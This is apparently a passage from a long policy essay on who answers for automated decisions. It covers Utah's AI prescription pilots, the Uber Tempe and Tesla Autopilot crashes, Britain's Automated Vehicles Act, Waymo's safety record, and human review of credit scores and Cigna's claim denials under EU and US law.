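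The argument is stronger where it compares the software with the practice it would replace. According to the memorandum, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. A patient whose request would get only a few seconds from a hurried clinician may lose little if software asks her eight sets of questions instead. However, the memorandum concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist who knows her or a doctor who can examine her has information that a text conversation lacks.

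Three months in, the trial had not yet produced evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most measurements of it for later phases. Physicians review every case in phases one and two, so the software saves them little work until phase three. Both the company and the state therefore have a reason to want the trial to advance.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in phase one about seven months after launch, though its description of phase two as a 10% sample does not match the agreement. Doctronic's 12-month term ended in October. In late October, the state's FAQ mentioned neither an extension nor a move to phase two, each of which needs the AI policy office's approval, so it is unclear whether the trial was still running in December 2026. Phase one is the last phase that anyone had publicly confirmed.

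### Who pays and who can lose a licence

A harmed patient can sue Doctronic just as she could without the agreement, because the state's promise binds only its licensing division. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for operating the service and requires it to cover any claims against the two state agencies that arise from its work. Those agencies decide when review ends but would not expect to pay for a bad decision. They answer to the legislature, which receives a yearly report on the trials.

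Doctronic's terms of service were another obstacle. As of May, they included a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The AI policy office proposed deleting the statement and lifting the damages limit for renewals, arguing that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. According to the FAQ, companies in the programme may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

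The FAQ also describes a duty to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure. The agreement signed in October 2025 has no such clause and requires only that Doctronic have adequate financial resources, so the duty may have come later. Insurance protects patients better than self-insurance because an insurer pays even if the company has run out of money, while self-insurance covers only as much as the company has set aside.

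Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar who sits on the state's advisory group, has called the contract murky on Doctronic's accountability for injuries, TechTarget reports. State officials stress that a licensed physician's name appears on every renewal and that licensing standards for physicians have not changed. The claim about standards is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician who only lends her name.

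In phase one, the reviewing physician reads and approves the case, so that promise probably doesn't protect her if she is careless. From phase two onwards, the named physician may not have seen the renewal before the patient took the medicine, and in phase three she may never see it. That puts her in much the same position as physicians who sign automated insurance denials. A patient could still name her in a malpractice suit. If the suit succeeded, she would be in a moral crumple zone, although the state would have spared her licence.

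It seems fair not to discipline a physician for a decision she did not make, but no one at Doctronic takes on an equivalent personal risk in her place. The company can lose only the agreement and, with it, its renewal business in Utah.

### First prescriptions, and a licence for software

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). According to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), this was the state's first such approval, and prices for the service start at $4.99 a month. Nolla's trial was one of three new ones that could end in care without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement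 Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla and its parent company, sets a 12-month term that starts when the service opens to customers.

A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician already chose for the patient, whereas Nolla's system chooses the treatment itself. The state has compensated for the lack of an earlier human judgement by keeping the possible harm small. The system may prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and must turn away or refer children, pregnant or breastfeeding patients, and people with severe acne.

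Nolla's trial also requires more physician review than Doctronic's. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription before it is issued. Nolla can apply to move to weekly reviews of prescriptions already issued once physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time and it has missed none of the exclusions across hundreds of cases. Later, physicians would check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Any severe reaction or critical failure would return the service to full review before prescribing, a step that Doctronic's original agreement did not spell out.

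The requirement to miss no exclusions is a good one, but it is a weaker test than it seems because most adults with mild acne will not trigger an exclusion. If 10 of the first 300 patients were pregnant and the system turned all 10 away, its true miss rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Testing the system on made-up patients would be faster, and the state says outside auditors will stress-test the safeguards.

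Trials like these expire, leaving open what should replace them. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI systems that work like clinicians need common standards for readiness, as doctors do. Utah officials have put a version of this idea to the medical board as one of several long-term models. The software would go through FDA-evaluated training instead of medical school, then serve a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and the licensing division would police it afterwards. Other models would keep the software under a collaborating physician or require evidence from structured clinical trials.

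The comparison with residency fits the phased trial well, since junior doctors also earn independence through supervised cases. It fits less well after the licence is granted, because a company can replace its model overnight, whereas a doctor changes little from one year to the next. Mello similarly warns that a vendor may make significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny that the first version received. A software licence would have to lapse, or require a new examination, whenever the company made a substantial change.

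Suspending an AI system would also differ from suspending a doctor, whose patients can see someone else. If one system handled most of a state's renewals, suspending it would interrupt treatment for all its patients at once, and that alone might make a regulator hesitate. As with the refund agent, a company or a person would still have to answer for what the software did.

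## Driverless cars and who answers when no one is driving

Utah plans to withdraw physicians from prescription renewals in stages. Driverless car companies have taken much the same approach with the person in the driver's seat, and some have removed that person entirely. Driving therefore offers evidence about who answers for a machine's decisions, both with and without a human supervisor.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the car may help with steering, braking and keeping its distance, but a person must watch the road the whole time and remains the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is switched on, so the person is no longer the driver, although at Level 3 someone must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, as long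 as the car stays within the area and conditions the system was designed for.

An automation level, like ExxonMobil's capability scale, describes what a system is designed to do. A company can still have a person supervise that system, as Uber did with the test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018.

### What the car detected in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian killed by an automated test car. The system was designed to do all the driving on a route that Uber had mapped beforehand, but Uber required an operator, that night Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The deployment was supervised, though Uber eventually meant the system to run without an operator.

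The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
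| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The system switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", its label for an unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | It reclassified her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one |
| 1.5 | 44 | It detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | It detected a bicycle directly in its path, recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
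| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without predicting where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the system to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Yet operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber knew about the hazard, since its training course prepared operators for it, but left them to handle it.

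The failure to brake also resulted from a design decision. Uber worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. So when avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the system waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator act, without warning her that it was waiting. After that second, the car braked hard only if the strongest braking Uber permitted could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking harder would have made the crash less severe. This left the most dangerous situations to the operator, and in Tempe the alarm sounded a fifth of a second before the impact.

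The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, got a broadly similar result with a dummy and a bicycle on a closed course. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to rank the commands so that the two systems could run together.

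### The operator and the company

Vasquez had the formal authority to override the car at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it.

The backup driver looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. One of those glances lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads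 guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, although the camera inside the car did not show where that phone was. Which phone she was looking at matters for the employer, because an operator who reads work messages may be doing something her job encourages.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E was at most about two-thirds on that trip, even if Vasquez took in everything whenever she looked up. It was probably lower for the average emergency, since noticing a hazard takes longer than a glance. She had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB calls what happened to her automation complacency, meaning that people stop monitoring a machine properly when it seldom fails. The effect grows as the machine gets better. The board concluded that humans are "very poor"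 at watching an automated system for its failures.

Each Uber test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a problem. They still identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. In the autumn of 2017 it also removed the second employee from each car, who sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events. A tablet had made the recording easier, and using one person per car let Uber test more cars. Vasquez now had to do both jobs, and nobody sat next to her who might have noticed her phone.

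The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

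This ranking is hard to reconcile with the board's own account of complacency. If people predictably stop watching, a company that relies mainly on their watching has chosen a safeguard that will predictably fail. But this only partly excuses Vasquez. She started a television programme before leaving the garage, against a rule she had learned in training, which is different from losing attention after an hour of empty road. She was closer to the engineer who turns off the prompt than to the reviewer in a moral crumple zone who never had a real chance to intervene.

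Uber and Vasquez faced very different consequences. In March 2019, a county prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). Her letter, barely a page long, did not explain why. She had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, and she returned it to that office to consider other charges. The office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had argued that she deserved a lighter sentence because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

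Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from a law journal at Arizona State University. Eight days after the crash, the state's governor suspended the company's permission to test there. Uber also had to explain its conduct to the NTSB in great detail, and it restored the second operator, added an alarm for inattentive operators and rewrote the braking rules. That is a good deal of accountability in Bovens's sense. The NTSB's report is the most thorough account of Uber's part in the death, but the NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

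### A jury divides the fault

In a later case, the driver was a customer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed but needs constant supervision. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

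In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). These compensation figures cover only Tesla's share, so total compensation must have been about $129 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

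Both sides agreed that McGee should have been watching the road, but they disagreed about whether Tesla was also responsible. Before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs said he had relied on Autopilot to slow down or stop when it detected an obstacle. Tesla told NPR that Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash because McGee was overriding it by pressing the accelerator, according to WYSU (2025). In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the car had no defect, that the company had given extensive warnings, and that McGee alone caused the crash.

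Tesla's best point is that the driver was pressing the accelerator. A driver who overrides the car's speed control can hardly complain that the car went too fast, but this driver had taken back only part of the driving. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) noted before the trial that pressing the pedal suspended the speed limit he had set and left some Autopilot features running. The parties disputed which ones, and in particular whether automatic emergency braking was still active. A driver might easily be unsure about this too, which makes the design and the warnings relevant even though he was negligent.

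Tesla had used the same defence in an earlier trial over a fatal crash. The plaintiff's side in that case included the driver, who had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had accepted no terms of use and read no warnings, so a promise by McGee to supervise the car could not count against them. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, but let the jury consider whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate.

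Deployers of office software can expect the same argument. A developer that tells users to check every output has given them a duty, but on the Florida jury's view it may keep a share of the responsibility, not necessarily the larger one, if it could foresee that they would not check. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages divide up the cause of the harm, while punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved. A company could be a minor cause of a death and still have been reckless, though it is fair to dispute whether Tesla was.

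Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August. In July, business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla. So did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counts only Tesla's own share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Tesla prefers to limit punitive damages to the amount of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

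Short of a full reversal, even the lowest of these figures is much larger than anything a court ordered Uber to pay over Tempe, where a company employee was at the wheel. The two outcomes are not directly comparable, since one came from a prosecution and a private settlement and the other from a civil trial. But they show that when a person is supervising, responsibility may be divided in almost any proportion, and that the division can take years to determine.

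### Putting the duty on a company

Britain has tried to settle in advance who answers when no one is driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats a car as travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or the road in order to step in at once. A car that needs a person to watch over it, as Vasquez's and McGee's did, therefore does not qualify, however well it drives.

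Each authorised model must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company that puts the car forward for approval. This may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two. According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, the company takes general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the legal test for self-driving. The duty lasts as long as the authorisation, so the company would still be responsible if a later software update made the car worse.

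The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on, if she is in a position to take control but is not doing so. With some exceptions, she commits no offence through the way the car drives, but she remains liable as a driver in other respects, such as keeping the car insured. The Act would not have protected either driver in the two American crashes, because Vasquez's job was to monitor an experimental car, and McGee was using a driver-assistance feature and had his foot on the accelerator.

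The Act keeps a 2018 law under which the insurer pays people injured in an accident caused by an automated car. The government can also order a company that has broken its obligations to put things right for road users. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, these orders can cover people who have suffered only inconvenience or annoyance. If nobody on board could take over the driving, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, and using an automated car without a driver or this oversight will be an offence.

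Most of this is not yet in force. The immunity is still marked "prospective" in the official copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, and a wiki article on the Act reports that the government has delayed full operation from 2026 to late 2027. The part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). A company can therefore apply to carry passengers before the rules on who answers for the driving take effect. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) describes the secondary legislation that the government still has to complete.

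California did the opposite, allowing driverless taxis on its roads long before its police had a way to deal with their traffic violations. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

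A notice carries no automatic fine, so in that respect a company is treated more leniently than a human driver who makes the same turn. But the notice reaches the department that grants the permits companies need to operate, and the department can restrict or suspend those permits. In October 2023 it had already suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a taxi company owned by General Motors, partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Three weeks before the suspension, a human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. General Motors abandoned the driverless taxi business at the end of 2024.

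When one company does all the driving, a regulator can stop all of it at once. No official could have suspended every Tesla driver in California, or every office worker who approves an AI system's proposals. The threat of suspension is severe, but a regulator might hesitate to carry it out, as with Utah's prescription software.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs taxis at Level 4 with nobody in the driving seat. In January 2026 one hit a student in Santa Monica, California, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB opened an investigation with two parties, the local police department and Waymo, and the federal road safety regulator began its own inquiry. Much of the Tempe investigation concerned where an employee had been looking, but the Waymo taxi had no employee at the wheel, so the questions can only be about the car and the company.

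*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study of crashes on Waymo trips without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rate with a human rate based on police-reported crashes in the same areas. The human rate excludes motorways, is adjusted for where Waymo's cars mostly drive, and includes an estimate for unreported minor injuries. The study counts every crash, whoever was at fault. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

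Small errors in the method could not explain differences this large, but the study has limits. Its researchers work for Waymo. The human rate depends on the estimate of unreported injuries, although this matters less for serious crashes, which rarely go unreported. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car with emergency braking would have a lower crash rate than the benchmark. Deaths are too rare to compare. At the recent American average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had fewer than one death over the whole distance. Waymo has since published figures for longer distances on its website.

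The study also does not show that removing the supervisor made the cars safer, because it did not compare them with the same cars under supervision. It does show that a car with no supervisor can have a good record and that the company responsible for that record is easy to identify, so less human review does not have to mean less accountability. In Tempe, the car had a supervisor and a developer, and the prosecutors, the board and the lawyers spent five years working out how to divide the blame between the two.

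### What a refund agent lacks

The permit is the simplest of several features of driving that help to explain this. Waymo cannot carry passengers in California without the state's permission, which gives officials a reason to ask questions and a penalty to impose if the answers are bad. Utah has something similar in its agreement with Doctronic. By contrast, an online shop needs no permission to let an agent refuse refunds, and no official would know that it had started.

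Compulsory insurance allows victims to claim compensation before anyone has settled who was to blame. In Britain, an injured cyclist will be able to claim from the car's insurer while the insurer and the manufacturer argue about the software. Compulsory insurance also gives insurers a financial reason to study a car's accident record and charge more if it is bad. Few laws require businesses to have similar insurance for decisions made by their office software.

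The Tempe investigators could follow the car's decisions to within hundredths of a second, and the same records contradicted Vasquez's statement that she had been using the tablet. An AI agent in an office can keep an equally detailed log, but an outside body may examine the records after a fatal crash, whereas Amazon decided for itself how much to publish about Kiro. Even in a lawsuit, the parties can dispute access to data. Tesla argued for a new trial partly because, it said, the judge had wrongly admitted evidence about the crash data.

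A crash is also hard to miss, because it leaves damage and usually witnesses. The rules of the road already define many of the errors that lead to one, and police forces have counted human drivers' crashes for decades, which makes it possible to say that Waymo has fewer. But when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may assume that she misread the returns policy, and she may not know that software made the decision. Nobody has counted how often the shop's employees used to get such cases wrong.

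Some of this would be easy to supply. A legislature could make the deployer answerable for an agent's decisions, as Britain has made a company answerable for each self-driving car, and the shop could have an outsider audit its logs. Making the harm visible is harder, because most refusals are correct and the wrong ones look the same. The shop could at least tell each customer that software refused her claim, explain why, and offer a review by a person. It could then count how often the reviewer reverses the decision, although the count would miss customers who did not ask for a review.

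## Credit scores, insurance denials and the person who signs

In the European Union, people can already demand a human review of some decisions that software makes about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might hope to avoid the article by having an employee sign each decision. In two disputes, one over German credit scores and one over American health insurance, a person or firm had formal authority to decide, but a score or a flag largely settled the outcome.

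### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, tells lenders how likely a consumer is to repay a loan. It assigns the consumer to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they have. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

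OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a German court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret Article 22. The Court's answer, *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), was its first interpretation of the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

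Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the term is broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for the effect, the German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is low. The Court therefore held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

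This reasoning makes the bank employee's signature irrelevant. The Court treated the step with effective authority as the decision, so it asked whether SCHUFA had produced the score automatically, and the employee had no part in that.

The Court said that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. If scoring counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain it but could not, since it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

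The ruling did not ban credit scoring. Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions in principle, even if the person affected never objects, but it allows them when they are necessary for a contract with that person, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. The person must then be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The German court doubted that its national law authorised such decisions, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

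The Court did not define "strongly", and whether a bank draws strongly on credit scores can depend on which applicants one counts. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 150 of them with low scores. It refuses 147 of those 150, and 170 of the other 850 for reasons such as low income. The bank could truthfully say that low scores account for fewer than half of its 317 refusals. But it refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, and the German court's finding was about those applicants.

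### What an explanation has to contain

A second case concerned a mobile phone contract in Austria that would have cost €10 a month. The operator refused the customer because of an automated credit assessment by another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires, and another court then had to decide what the agency should disclose.

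According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. For example, it could tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few customers could understand it. An agency that considers the information a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. SCHUFA gave OQ a score and a broad outline of its method, which would probably fail this standard.

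Such an explanation helps a customer find a mistake in her data more than it helps her challenge a bad rule. If the agency told her that two more years at the same address would have earned her the contract, she would know what had counted against her, but not whether people who move often are less likely to pay their phone bills.

### Cigna's batches of denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica used internal documents and interviews with former staff to report how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled some of these reviews. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", lists the illnesses for which Cigna accepts certain tests and treatments. If the diagnosis on a bill is not listed for that procedure, the system marks the claim for denial. A medical director, a doctor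 employed by Cigna, then signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, which is roughly two months of full-time work for 80 doctors. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in that period. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

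The economics resemble those of the refund desk. An ordinary denial went through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests themselves. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. PxDx made denials cheap too, so Cigna could stop paying these claims without reviewing them. In 2014 it added a nerve test to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Patients had benefited when a review was not worth its cost, but after the change they or their doctors bore the loss.

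Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand whether or not they were correct. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor read the record seven months after the test and found it justified, and Cigna paid.

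Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a July statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay physicians faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. On its website, Cigna says the system covers about 50 procedures, operates only after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. A physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and a provider in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for it. Cigna also says savings go to its clients, such as employers, and its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

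Much of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, the system checked about five million claims in those two months, which is plausible for an insurer that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. The low cost of each claim and the option to resubmit limit the harm. But Cigna and Muney disagree about what the doctors did before they signed, and neither the 94% nor the option to resubmit is relevant to that. Cigna says that its medical directors review claims whose codes do not match, while Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviews them.

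### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna asked the judge, Dale Drozd, to dismiss the case, but the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of it to continue. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used the system. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

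Drozd reached a similar conclusion about a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care on medical grounds. He reasoned that if doctors spend 1.2 seconds on each request, they cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage a judge assumes that most of the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd found only that such signatures could be unlawful, not that Cigna's were. He dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, but he let them try again.

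Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because they lacked evidence that the system had handled their bills. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that these three had not received one. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of the system but could not prove it. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common difficulty in such lawsuits. A letter may not tell a patient much, either. Randall Rentsch received one that mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned what Cigna was doing from ProPublica's article, about five years after the date Cigna gives for his denial.

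In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would give the plaintiffs until 29 October, if the judge approves, to ask him to let them represent other patients. The trial was scheduled for November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut.

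### Two ways to tell who decided

The two courts relied on different evidence of effective authority:

| | SCHUFA | Cigna |
|---|---|---|
| Formal decision-maker | The lender | A doctor employed by the insurer |
| What largely settles the outcome | Another company's score | A mismatch between two codes |
| Evidence | Banks refuse almost everyone with a low score | Doctors allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on each case |
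| Who would have to answer | The company that produces the score | The insurer that set up the system |

The first test measures how often the person follows the software, and the second measures how much she examines before deciding, so the two can produce opposite results. A loan officer who studies every file may still refuse nearly everyone with a low score because she agrees with the scores. She has real authority, but under the SCHUFA ruling the score would probably still count as a decision. Another officer might glance at each file for two seconds and approve one in ten low-scoring applicants at random. She would seem more independent on the first test, despite knowing almost nothing about the applicants.

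Response times, which Singapore's framework advises companies to track, are strong evidence only when they are extremely short, as they reportedly were at Cigna. A longer time is much weaker evidence of a real review, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. The SCHUFA test is more practical for the applicant, who can rely on it without the bank's records of how long each employee spent.

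The Cigna doctors also had more than a pseudo-choice, because a doctor who rejected the system's result could presumably have had the claim paid. But they lacked time and the patient's file, and the company controlled both. Dopke's name appeared on van Terheyden's letter and later in the press, although Cigna's management had decided to add procedures to the list and its lawyers had approved the scheme. That puts her partly in a moral crumple zone. She is still partly responsible, because a doctor who has not opened the file should know that she has no basis for signing a statement that a test was "not medically necessary".

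### What the rules require of a reviewer

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, tries to ensure that a reviewer can do more than sign. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The developer must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The developer can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As adopted, the article requires that reviewers be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

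- Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. A loan officer who sees only a number between 0 and 100 could not do this.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
- Interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available. For a credit score, this might mean knowing how many people with the same score failed to repay.
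- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it safely. This matters more for a machine than for a score.

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

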